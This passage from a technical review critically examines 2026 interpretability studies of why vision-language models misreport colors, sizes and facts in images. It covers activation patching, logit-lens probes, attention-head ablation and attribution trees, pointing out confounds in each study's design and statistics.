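Sun and colleagues interpret these as three different problems: memory overriding vision in GPT-5, competition between the two in Claude Opus 4.1, and limited vision in the Qwen models.

The error rates on the changed pictures partly support this. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was wrong on 82% of the changed illusions but also on 76% of the changed controls. It usually failed to report the difference even without a famous illusion in the picture, so in most of its errors the answer "same" seems to have filled in for missing information. GPT-5 was wrong on 96% of the illusions and 48% of the controls. About half of its errors on the illusions could have the same cause as Qwen's, but the rest appeared only when the picture looked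 like a known illusion.

That second half is the best evidence for override in these experiments. But while the surrounding shapes may trigger a memory, they also affect the visual tokens on the targets and could make the sizes harder to compare, as they do for people. An unfamiliar arrangement with the same number of shapes around the targets would be a fairer control.

Sun and colleagues also varied the strength of the change in ten steps. GPT-5's accuracy on the illusions stayed between 0% and 5% throughout, which they take as a sign of complete override. But its accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the change got stronger. A larger difference should be easier to see, so these steps may not measure how visible the change was.

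Finally, they told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. GPT-5's accuracy on the changed size illusions rose by 64 points, which the researchers see as proof that it already had the visual ability. But its accuracy on the original illusions fell by 84 points, so it usually got the equal targets wrong. A model that had switched its default answer from "same" to "different" would show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by about 6 points on both kinds of picture, which a switch of default can't explain.

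## Does swapping internal states show what causes the wrong answer?

Changing a picture or a prompt shows how a model's answer responds, but not which internal states produce it. Activation patching tests those states by copying them from one run into another. Three studies from 2026 used it on VLMs and reached conclusions that seem incompatible: that models encode the right color but don't use it, that the right answer in the middle layers has no effect on the output, and that models follow the image by default. Differences in what the studies swapped explain most of the conflict.

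### What to swap, and in which direction

In a patching experiment, the states come from a donor run and go into a receiving run. At layer $\ell$, the receiving run's state at position $i$ becomes

$$\tilde h_{\ell,i} = \begin{cases} h^{\text{donor}}_{\ell,i} & \text{if } i \in S \\ h^{\text{receiving}}_{\ell,i} & \text{if } i \notin S, \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the set of positions they swap.

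The donor run determines what a swap can reveal, because only differences between the two runs can have an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping states between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This swap can find the parts of the model that deal with the person, but not the parts that make the answer a country, since both runs need a country. Similarly, swapping between images of a blue and a yellow banana traces the color, while swapping between two questions about the same banana shows how the model handles the question.

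The direction of copying also matters. Copying states from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether those states are enough to restore the right answer, while copying the other way tests whether the model needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. If the right answer requires two states, A and B, and both are damaged, repairing A alone won't restore the answer, although damaging A alone in a working run would break it. If either state is enough, repairing A restores the answer, but damaging A alone in a working run doesn't change it because B is still intact.

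Whether swapping internal states corrects a wrong answer depends on which tokens are swapped and in which layer. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that seven models answered correctly on a clean photograph but wrongly on a blurred, noisy or darkened one. They then copied states from the clean run into the failing run. In the first layer they tested, swapping all the image tokens corrected 92–100% of the answers, while swapping all the text tokens after the image corrected 1–3%. In the last layer they tested, swapping the image tokens corrected 0–2% and swapping the text tokens corrected 99–100%. The image-token swap lost half of its effect at around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4. If swapping image tokens in a late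 layer has no effect, the model may therefore still have used them earlier.

In between, there is a band 1.3 to 4.4 layers wide, depending on the model, where either clean image tokens or clean text tokens alone would correct at least half of the answers. This is roughly the case where either A or B is enough, so damaging only the image tokens there would leave many answers intact, even though those tokens contain what the model needs.

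Some swaps must produce the donor's first word, so their success doesn't show where a decision happens. One is replacing the answer position's final state. Another is replacing the states at every position in a layer, because all later layers then receive exactly what they received in the donor run.

The way researchers score a swap can also change the conclusion. When Salazar and colleagues tried to restore an object's location by patching text tokens, the model's top word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. The swap looked like a failure when judged by the right answer's probability, which was low. Among the four allowed answers (top, bottom, left and right), however, the right one ranked first every time.

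### Replacing a blue banana with a yellow one

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of everyday objects in unusual colors, each with a normally colored counterpart. They applied the logit lens at the answer position to find where the seen color's score rose above the expected color's. This happened about 36% of the way through the layers of DeepSeek-Janus and 71% of the way through those of Qwen2-VL 7B, with the other models in between.

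By this measure, blue-banana errors are a minority. In the last layer, the expected color was ahead in 808 of 4,930 cases (about 16%). The count ranged from 22 of 493 for LLaVA-OneVision to 212 of 493 for the 8B version of InternVL2.

They then ran nine of the models on 100 recolored pictures each, replacing states in a layer near the crossover with states from the normal version of the same picture. They counted how many answers flipped from the seen color to the expected one. The table shows results for four of the models.

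| Model | All tokens | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across all nine models, swapping all tokens flipped 60–84% of answers, while swapping only the last token flipped 0–1%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the layers around the crossover cause the decision and that failures come from "arbitration", meaning how the model weighs the seen color against the expected one.

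The all-token result can't support the claim about layers. The swap replaces everything the later layers receive, so the model should name the color it would have named for the normal picture. Swapping all the tokens in layer 3 should have the same effect.

The swap doesn't show that a prior caused the wrong answer either. The donor picture contains a yellow banana, so "yellow" is both the expected answer and a correct description of what the model now receives. A model with no expectations about bananas would change its answer in the same way. A donor picture with a green banana would help separate the two explanations. If the answer changed to "green", the model would be reading the donor's color, and if it changed to "yellow", the model would be falling back on an expectation.

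The researchers also note that none of the 900 swaps changed an answer from the expected color to the one in the image, and they interpret this as evidence that the effect runs in one direction. But the donor run's input did not include a blue banana, so there was no blue to transfer.

The image-only swaps are more informative because they leave the text tokens unchanged. They show that the model reads the color from the image tokens at or after the swapped layer. The last-token result is consistent with this, because the answer position can still read the color from the image tokens in later layers, as in the swaps by Zhou and colleagues.

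In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, the text tokens also matter. Swapping everything flipped 82 answers, while swapping only the image tokens flipped 57, so at least 25 answers flipped only when the text tokens changed too. Swapping the text tokens alone flipped none, probably because the image tokens still encoded blue. The text tokens seem to hold a copy of the color that can sometimes preserve the answer.

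These results cover only answers that were right before the swap. The experiment turns "blue" into "yellow" by changing the visual information in the model, whereas in a blue-banana error the model answers "yellow" while the picture still shows blue. The experiment shows that image tokens carry the color when the model answers correctly, but it doesn't explain why the model fails in other cases.

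### Do the failures look different inside?

The case for arbitration rests more on a comparison between right and wrong answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured how strongly a model encodes the unusual color by the distance between its states for the two pictures,

$$d = \lVert h^{\text{recolored}} - h^{\text{normal}} \rVert_2 ,$$

at three-quarters of the way to the crossover. If the model failed because it hardly registered the blue, $d$ should be smaller when it answers "yellow".

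In six of the ten models, the distance did not differ reliably between successes and failures. In three others, it was larger for failures. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B had a larger average distance for successes, at 32.0 for 460 successes and 26.8 for 33 failures (p = 0.002). This is also the only difference that remains significant after a standard correction for running ten tests. Weaker encoding may therefore contribute to this model's errors, which matters because many of the resolution experiments used it. But the 13B version showed the opposite pattern, with a distance of 26.6 for successes and 32.9 for failures.

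The distance includes every difference between the two pictures, so the researchers also trained linear probes. The probes already had an AUROC of 0.865 to 1.000 a tenth of the way through the layers. Their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it was 0.653 for successes and 0.650 for failures, which gives no sign of the weaker encoding that the distances suggest.

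However, these probes may not detect the particular color. According to the paper's limitations section, probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. If the existing probes only distinguish recolored pictures from normal ones, they would succeed on a state that encodes that a banana looks odd but not that it is blue.

The way the study separates successes from failures is also a problem. It counts 212 of InternVL2-8B's 493 cases (43%) as failures because the expected color had the higher score. In a later experiment, the same model is 83.6% accurate on 293 pictures from the same set before any intervention. The two measures apparently score answers differently, and perhaps more than half of the 212 cases counted as failures were right answers in practice. Mixing right answers into the failure group would make the groups look alike even if real failures were poorly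 encoded. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two measures are closer, at 93% and 86%.

Across seven models, the success rate correlated at 0.847 with the gap between the two colors' scores in the last layer, but at only 0.198 with encoding strength. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that failures arise after encoding. But the study defines success by which color scores higher in the last layer, so the gap was almost certain to predict the success rate.

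The low correlation for encoding strength is also weak evidence, because it comes from only seven models and distances aren't directly comparable between them. The average distance is 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT and 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus, but models differ in the overall size of their state vectors, so a distance 47 times larger doesn't mean 47 times more information about color. Comparing successes and failures within each model avoids this scale problem and is better evidence.

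The researchers then tried to correct the errors in two ways. First, they averaged the states for recolored and normal pictures separately and added the difference between the two averages to the state at every position. Second, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a state into many separate features. They strengthened 50 features that were more active for recolored pictures and weakened 50 that were more active for normal ones.

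At its best setting, steering raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 83.6% to 87.4% for InternVL2-8B and from 88.4% to 91.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. After subtracting answers that became wrong, it fixed about 15% to 29% of the errors, depending on the model. That is only 6 to 11 pictures per model, and the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new pictures because these are the best results from several layers and steering strengths.

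For InternVL2, steering worked best in layer 3 and raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points at the crossover. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that an intervention has to come before the model's answer is set. The result also fits weak encoding, since steering in an early layer strengthens the difference between a recolored and a normal picture before the model has used it. Because the steering averages over many colors, it may represent "this object has an unusual color" more than "blue". Applying it to pictures of ordinary yellow bananas would show whether it improves the model's use of the picture or just makes the expected color less likely.

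### The right answer in the middle layers

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, patched runs in which the model had answered incorrectly. The study collected 200 errors from each of three models on POPE, a benchmark with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It applied the logit lens at the last text token and counted the true answer as encoded if it was the top word in at least one middle layer. Zhang then replaced states in the failing run with states from a question the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the wrong answer became right.

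| Model | True answer on top in a middle layer | Answers corrected by a swap | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | 1 of 50, at best | 10.6% |

Zhang concludes that the signal in the middle layers does not cause the final answer, and describes the flip rates as far below a 5% threshold. The observed rates are that low, but the upper confidence limits for all three models are above 5%, so true rates of 5–7% remain possible for each. Ruling these out would take at least 72 pairs per model with no flips.

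The choice of donor is a more serious problem. Suppose a photograph contains a chair and the model wrongly says "no". Zhang required the donor to have the opposite true answer, so it came from a question where the model correctly said "no". The swap therefore copies a state from one "no" run into another to test whether the answer changes to "yes". Almost any theory of how the model works predicts that this will fail.

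Zhang had good reason to avoid donors with the same true answer, because such a donor could transplant its own "yes" without testing the signal already in the failing run. But the stricter design doesn't test that signal either, because the swap can overwrite it. A better test would remove the middle-layer "yes" from the failing run and measure whether the final score for "yes" falls.

Zhang's choice of positions also made an effect unlikely. Zhang swapped one position at a time: the first token of the prompt, the last visual token or the last text token. The first token contains no information from the image or the question, so swapping it changes nothing. The last visual token is one of 576 in LLaVA-1.5. Bhutani and colleagues had to swap the 12 to 23 most influential tokens in the image encoder to recover half as many answers as a full swap did. When they chose tokens at random, they needed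 four to fifteen times as many.

Zhang also swapped the outputs of single attention heads. For Qwen2.5-VL, the paper reports no flips in 12,600 attempts, but the numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs it lists multiply to 100,800. Either way, the swaps reuse the same 50 or so pairs, so they aren't thousands of independent tests, and the problem with the donors affects all of them.

Zhang did correct some answers by swapping one head in layer 20 of InternVL3, 13 of 50 in one sample and 16 of 50 in another. The head puts 96% of its attention on its own position and 0.3% on visual tokens. Replacing its output with zeros corrected 5 of 50 answers, and replacing it with random noise corrected 7. Swapping the neighboring head instead corrected none. Since the donors had no "yes" to transfer, the swap probably changes close decisions by disturbing the head, rather than by transferring a correct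 answer.

### Do the middle layers just favor "yes"?

The high encoding rates may have a simpler explanation. With only two plausible answers and 12 to 21 layers to check, a model whose answer switches between "yes" and "no" across those layers would pass Zhang's test on every error. A model whose middle layers favor "yes" for every picture would pass whenever it wrongly answered "no".

Zhang's classification of errors lets us check this. It assigns each model a usual direction, "yes" or "no". An error in that direction counts as "prior-override", regardless of which answer ranks highest in the middle layers. An error in the other direction counts as "encoded but disconnected" if the true answer ranked highest in a middle layer, and as "perception failure" if it didn't.

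| Model | Usual direction | Prior-override | Encoded but disconnected | Perception failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Yes | 52 | 148 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 158 | 18 | 24 |
| InternVL3-8B | No | 84 | 16 | 100 |

For LLaVA-1.5, this means 148 wrong "no" answers and 52 wrong "yes" answers. In all 148 wrong "no" cases, "yes" ranked highest in a middle layer. The overall rate of 74.5% is 149 of 200 errors, so "no" ranked highest in a middle layer for only one of the 52 wrong "yes" answers. Middle layers that favor "yes" regardless of the picture would produce this split.

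Another of Zhang's measurements fits this. On questions LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly, the true answer was among the top five words in 57.7% of cases at layer 18 and 98.5% at layer 19. If "yes" and "no" are about equally common, always favoring one of them would score about 50%, so 57.7% is not much better.

The explanation fits the other models less well. Qwen2.5-VL ranked "no" first in a middle layer for 18 of its 42 wrong "yes" answers, and InternVL3 did so for 16 of 116, so their middle layers don't always favor "yes". But the 68.5% figure for InternVL3 conflicts with the table, which lists 100 of its 200 errors as lacking the true answer in the middle layers, so at most 50% can have it there. The two figures may come from different errors or different layers.

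The classes also don't match the distinction between retrieval failure and prior override that their names suggest. Zhang describes LLaVA-1.5 as leaning toward "yes", yet three-quarters of its errors were "no" answers. If its usual direction were "no", the same 148 errors would count as prior-override.

Zhang offers two corrections as evidence that the classes are real. For LLaVA-1.5, adding layer 12's word scores to the final scores corrected 122 of 142 errors in the "encoded but disconnected" class and none of 51 in the "prior-override" class. But if layer 12 nearly always favors "yes", adding its scores will correct only wrong "no" answers. Adding them also corrected 6 of 7 "perception failures", where the middle layers supposedly lacked the right answer.

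For the other two models, the correction was a prompt telling the model to say "yes" when in doubt. It corrected 31 of 158 "prior-override" errors in Qwen2.5-VL and 19 of 89 in InternVL3, but almost no errors in the other classes. Again, the "prior-override" errors in these models are the wrong "no" answers, which are the only errors such a prompt could correct. Zhang reports that neither correction improves accuracy when applied to all questions, as we would expect if both mainly push the model toward "yes".

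### Attention heads that supply the usual color

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used pictures from the same collection as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues but varied the question instead of the picture. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?"

The models answered at least 86% of the "here" questions correctly. On the "usually" questions, their accuracy was 92–96% for a red strawberry but only 18–56% for a blue one. So the more common error was the reverse of the blue banana error, with the models giving the color in the image when asked for the usual color.

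To find the parts of the model behind the choice, Lietzow and colleagues swapped states at the answer position between the two questions, in both directions. They scored each swap by

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{receiving}}}{\Delta_{\text{donor}} - \Delta_{\text{receiving}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the usual color minus the score of the seen color. If $\Delta$ is 3 in the "usually" run and −5 in the "here" run, and copying one head's output from the "here" run lowers it to 1, then $R$ is (1 − 3)/(−5 − 3) = 0.25. The head accounts for a quarter of the difference between the two runs.

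Most heads scored close to zero. The 2.5% to 4.8% that stood out were mostly in the second half of the network and included heads that worked against the donor's answer. The researchers then set the outputs of the supporting heads to zero at the answer position. The table shows how often this changed an answer to the competing color.

| Model | Pictures used, of 467 | Heads removed | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
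|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

This is good evidence that the heads help supply the usual color when the question asks for it. Removing the heads that worked against the donor's answer flipped at most 19.2% of "usually" answers, so the effect isn't just damage from removing influential heads. Some of the late heads write a color almost directly into the output, while earlier ones change what information the answer position collects. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads shift attention away from the image for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, they attend to the image about equally for both questions but extract different information from it.

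Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need these heads to use prior knowledge instead. But they found the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture. That comparison picks out heads that respond to words like "usually", and could miss heads that read the color from the image for both questions.

The researchers checked this by keeping the question fixed and comparing the recolored picture with the original. Removing the heads found this way flipped 40.6% of "here" answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only 1.4% of "usually" answers, the reverse of the main result. LLaVA-NeXT showed a similar reversal, with 32.1% and 3.8%. In the two PaliGemma models, "usually" answers still flipped more often. So in some models, answers based on the image also depend on a small set of heads. The researchers still consider the image route more robust, because 40.6%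 is below the 68–96% in the main experiment.

Testing one head at a time can miss a real cause. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing all 21 heads flipped 68.4% of "usually" answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, removing any single head was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B, however, removing just one head flipped 58.7%.

The same heads seem to handle more than color. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search with pictures such as a snowplow clearing sand, and again found 66 of the 74 supporting heads. Removing the heads this search selected flipped 38–59% of prior-based answers and 4–14% of image-based ones, but each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

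### From correct answers to errors

Lietzow and colleagues kept only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. That makes sense for studying how a model switches between two sources of information, but it excludes every error in which the model gives an object's usual color instead of the color in the picture, such as answering "red" when asked about a blue strawberry.

The table compares the three patching designs.

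| | Receiving run | Donor run | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Recolored object, mostly answered correctly | Same object in its normal color | All tokens, image tokens, text tokens or last token |
| Zhang | Wrong yes/no answer | Another question, correctly answered with the same word | One token at a time |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Recolored object, both questions answered correctly | Same picture with the other question | Last token |

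Together, the studies show that a model can read a color from its visual tokens and that a small set of later heads can replace it with the usual color, so prior override is possible. The studies don't show that these heads cause the model to say "yellow" when asked about a blue banana. Zhang's null result doesn't count against that idea, since the donors had no right answer to transfer.

The pictures that Lietzow and colleagues excluded would allow a direct test. Each model answered at least 86% of the "here" questions correctly, so it made up to about 65 errors on the 467 pictures. If prior override causes these errors, removing the heads should change many of the "yellow" answers to "blue". If the model never encoded the blue well enough, it should keep answering "yellow" or give another wrong color.

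Another test would be to copy states from a correct run into a failing one. Bhutani and colleagues show that this can correct the answer, but they caused the errors by blurring or darkening the photograph, so missing detail was the cause by design. Correcting such an answer with clean image tokens confirms what the resolution account predicts for a degraded image, but it doesn't show how often that account applies to ordinary photographs. They also found that probes and the logit lens could still read the answer from states in later layers, although swapping the image tokens there no longer corrected it.

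A repair experiment also needs a control for the disturbance that any swap causes. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) tests models on choosing items that meet several constraints, and induces failures by making one of the wrong items look more attractive. Replacing all of a 3B Qwen model's prompt states in the first layer with those from the matching clean run corrected 96% of the selected failures. The control, which used clean states from an unrelated problem, corrected none.

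For a blue banana, a suitable donor is harder to find. Swapping in visual-token states from another question about the same picture would change nothing, because those states don't depend on the question. A useful donor would be a blue object of the same shape and size that the model doesn't associate with a particular color. If swapping in its visual tokens corrected the answer, the banana's own tokens may have encoded blue too weakly. But the swap would also remove the cue that the object is a banana, so researchers would need a second donor, such as a more vividly blue banana, to tell whether the correction came from a stronger color signal or a weaker association with yellow.

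## What share of errors comes from each cause?

Activation patching is hard to use on thousands of ordinary errors because every picture needs a suitable donor. Veikherman and colleagues instead used a probe, which doesn't need a donor, to estimate how many errors are visual-utilization failures, their term for the errors that the readout account describes.

### A probe that reads the model's own vocabulary

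The researchers tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that labels the locations and attributes of objects. The photographs contain more than 17 objects on average. Each question asks for the color, material or shape of one object, and the prompt lists the possible answers (11 colors, 15 materials or 5 shapes).

Suppose a model calls a red traffic light green. The probe applies the logit lens to every visual token inside the traffic light's box and compares the rank of "red" with the ranks of the other colors. For visual token $k$ at layer $\ell$, the score is

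$$s_\ell(k) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{u \in C} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{rank}_\ell(k,u) > r_\ell(k)\right],$$

where $C$ contains the competing colors, each in four spellings, and $r_\ell(k)$ is the best rank of any spelling of "red". With ten other colors there are 40 competing spellings. If "red" ranks above 36 of them, the score is 0.9.

Averaging over the tokens in the box gives one score per layer, and a logistic regression on these scores predicts whether the evidence for "red" is present. A second probe tests whether the model's states locate the object. Its most accurate version uses attention from the object's name in the question to the tokens inside and outside the box. An error counts as a visual-utilization failure only if both probes succeed. Together, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

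This design avoids some problems of ordinary probes. The regression receives one number per layer instead of thousands, so it is much less able to memorize its training examples. It can also use only evidence that the model's output layer can turn into words.

By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were visual-utilization failures. The remaining 15.6% and 30.0% include errors from coarse tokens, but also errors where the encoder never learned the relevant distinction.

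### How the theorem bounds the true share

To allow for false detections and missed evidence, Veikherman and colleagues also ran the probe on altered versions of the same pictures. One version, $X_-$, adds noise to the object. The other, $X_+$, leaves the object alone and blurs everything around it. Let $M = 1$ mean that the probe detects the evidence, and let $\mu$ be the true share of errors where the tokens contain it. With all probabilities taken over the errors, the theorem states that

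$$1 - \frac{P(M(X)=0)}{P(M(X_-)=0)} \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{P(M(X)=1)}{P(M(X_+)=1)} .$$

The theorem depends on an assumption called probe dominance, which has two parts. When the evidence is missing from the original tokens, the probe must fail to detect it at least as often as it does after the noise. When the evidence is present, the probe must detect it at least as often as it does after the blurring.

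The lower bound follows from the first part. Errors without evidence make up a share $1-\mu$ of all errors, and the probe detects nothing in at least $P(M(X_-)=0)$ of them. The total rate of non-detection, $P(M(X)=0)$, is therefore at least $(1-\mu)\,P(M(X_-)=0)$, and rearranging gives the bound.

For LLaVA, the lower bound is 77.5%. The probe detected no evidence in 15.6% of the original errors, so

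$$0.775 = 1 - \frac{0.156}{P(M(X_-)=0)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(M(X_-)=0) = \frac{0.156}{0.225} \approx 0.69 .$$

After the noise, then, the probe failed to detect the evidence in about 69% of the errors and still detected it in 31%. For Qwen, whose lower bound is 61.0%, the same calculation gives about 77% and 23%. (In the noise experiment, LLaVA's detection rate on unaltered pictures is 86.5%, not 84.4%. With that figure, the bound would imply non-detection in about 60% of errors after the noise.)

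The assumption therefore means that when LLaVA's tokens lack the evidence, the probe wrongly detects it at most 31% of the time. If the real rate were 50%, the lower bound would drop to 69%, and at 70% it would drop to 48%.

We can't check this bound directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence, and it could be wrong in either direction. If the tokens show a table but not what it is made of, the output layer may still rank "wood" highly because many tables are wooden. Heavy noise can hide the table and remove that cue, so false detections may be more common in the original pictures than in the noisy ones. But the objects remain identifiable at the chosen noise level, so some of the 31% are probably correct detections, which would make the bound too conservative.

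The upper bound is less useful. Blurring the surroundings raised LLaVA's detection rate only to 88.8%, which puts the bound at about 95%.

### Boosting attention to the object

If the tokens contain the evidence, helping the model use them should correct some wrong answers. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from every text token to the object's visual tokens in every layer and head, multiplying their weight relative to all other tokens by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't.

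The boost doesn't change the visual tokens, so any answer it corrects must have come from information already in them, or from luck. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for failed readout than the probe is on its own.

Still, about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence stayed wrong, so the intervention confirms far fewer readout failures than the 84.4% estimate implies. The diagnosis could be correct anyway, because more attention can't fix every kind of readout failure.

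The 12% figure also needs explaining, because if the tokens really lacked the evidence, the boost should have corrected those errors only by luck. Luck could account for a good part of the figure, since a model that drops a wrong shape and picks one of the other four at random is right a quarter of the time. The probe may also have missed evidence in some of these cases. Boosting attention to a random region of the same size would show how many corrections come from just disturbing the model, but the study doesn't report that control.

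The boost also made 4.7% of the right answers wrong. If the correction rates hold for LLaVA, which got 39.2% of the questions wrong, then out of 1,000 questions the boost would correct about 91 of 392 errors and make about 29 of 608 right answers wrong. That would reduce the total number of errors by roughly 16%.

### What the 84% leaves out

The probe is given the object's box, while the model has to find the object in a crowded photograph. If the model reads the color of the wrong car, the probe can still find the right color in the right box, and the error counts as a visual-utilization failure. The 84.4% is therefore not limited to errors where the model looked at the right place. Distraction by the object's surroundings probably isn't the main problem, though, since blurring them lowered LLaVA's error rate only from 39.2% to 36.6%.

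The probe also tests whether the tokens contain evidence for the right answer, not whether that evidence is stronger than the evidence for the model's answer. The tokens on a traffic light might support "red" for the lamp and "black" for the housing. If the model answers "black" and the label is "red", the probe may detect "red" even though "black" has equally good support. Running the probe on the model's wrong answer as well would show how often this happens.

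Some of the labels are questionable too. To get short lists of answers, the researchers merged the dataset's finer labels, so "beige" became "white" and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong. A probe trained on the same labels can learn that octagons count as triangular and then detect "evidence" for the official answer. The model may have encoded the sign correctly, in which case neither coarse visual tokens nor failed readout would explain the error.

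Color is also much easier to encode in visual tokens than identity. Veikherman and colleagues point out that a small patch near the center of a red wooden table may be enough to tell its color, while seeing whether the table is round requires its outline. Similarly, a bird can be large enough for a model to encode "white" but too small to encode "egret".

The study breaks its estimates down by attribute but not by object size. This is the most important gap for the resolution account, which predicts that the share of errors with detectable evidence falls as the token span shrinks. In LLaVA-1.5, cropping fixed about half of the errors on small text but only an eighth of those on large text, so an average over all sizes could hide a big difference. The researchers could test this with their existing data by plotting the probe's detection rate against token span.

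### An attribution tree based on the model's answers

Behavioral tests can also sort errors, without assuming that a probe is right. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the edited animals) ran such tests on Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their questions required a fact about something in a picture, such as where an insect is native. One set of 2,116 questions covered plants and animals, and another of 4,863 covered celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The researchers removed any question that one of the models could answer from a blank white image.

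Their attribution tree begins with a recognition check. Given a picture of a pale tussock moth, the model has to say "yes" when asked whether the picture shows one and "no" when asked about three other names from the same broad group. If it fails, the error counts as an "unknown entity". If it passes but answers the factual question wrong, the researchers repeat the question with the moth's name in it. The error counts as an "unrecallable fact" if the model now answers correctly and an "unknown fact" if it is wrong again.

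The table gives the range over the four models, as a percentage of all questions.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |
| Correct answer | up to 20.8 | up to 34.9 |

These figures are not shares of errors. Gemma answered 65.1% of the second set incorrectly, so unknown facts made up about 57% of its errors there. Neither coarse visual tokens nor failed readout explains those errors, because the model also failed when it didn't have to recognize anything.

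Errors caused by facts the model can't recall fit the readout account most closely. Venhoff and colleagues found that 11 of 14 VLMs were worse at recalling facts than the language models they were built on. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues report in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* that VLMs' ability to recall facts about something halved when they had to rely on an image of it instead of its name.

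But the recognition check may be too easy to separate this failure from coarse tokens. The check picks the wrong names at random from the same broad group, so an egret's alternatives might include a duck, an owl and a robin. A model that has encoded only "white wading bird" could pass. It might then answer the factual question as if the bird were a heron, but answer correctly once the question includes the word "egret". The tree would record an unrecallable fact, even though the visual tokens had too little detail to identify the bird. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the check with a representation too coarse for the factual question.

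"Unknown entity" is just as ambiguous, because the tokens may be too coarse, the encoder may never have learned the distinction, or the model may not know the name.

The tree has one more branch for poor images, but its size doesn't show how common such images are. The researchers created these cases by blurring, shrinking and adding noise to pictures until the model stopped recognizing the object, then kept only as many as there were unknown entities.

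### Predicting the cause and choosing a remedy

Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict each decision in the tree before the model starts its answer. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, which is the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. A random probe's score roughly equals the percentage of positive cases, so each score must be compared with its own baseline. The last column shows scores for probes trained on the second set of questions and tested on plants and animals.

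| Decision | Best probe | Random | Tested on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognize the entity? | 86.7 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| Is the picture degraded or the entity unknown? | 97.0 | 31.4 | 84.9 |
| Is the answer to the factual question right? | 62.7 | 29.6 | 51.9 |
| Would naming the entity correct the answer? | 53.5 | 49.8 | 50.8 |

The degraded pictures contain blur and noise, while the pictures of unknown entities don't, so a probe could score 97.0 by detecting the damage without detecting whether anything needed for recognition is missing. In the last row, which matters most for the readout account, the best probe barely beat guessing. So the researchers could identify unrecallable facts by asking a second question, but they could hardly predict them from the model's internal states.

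Next, they used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, which GPT-5 then supplied. For a degraded picture, GPT-5 produced a cleaner image. For an unknown entity, it identified and described the entity, and for an unknown fact, it provided up to three relevant facts. For an unrecallable fact, it rewrote the question to include the name the tested model had given. The tested model then answered again.

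Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points across the eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was for Qwen3-VL-8B on plants and animals, from 6.3% to 45.6%. In most combinations, the facts that GPT-5 supplied contributed most to the gain.

These gains are weak evidence that the predicted causes are right. A fact from GPT-5 may contain the answer, which would help no matter what caused the original error. Comparing these gains with those from giving every question the same help, or from assigning the remedies at random, would show how much matching remedies to predicted causes contributes. The unrecallable-fact remedy is the most informative, because it adds no outside knowledge about the entity.

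### Why the shares change with the dataset

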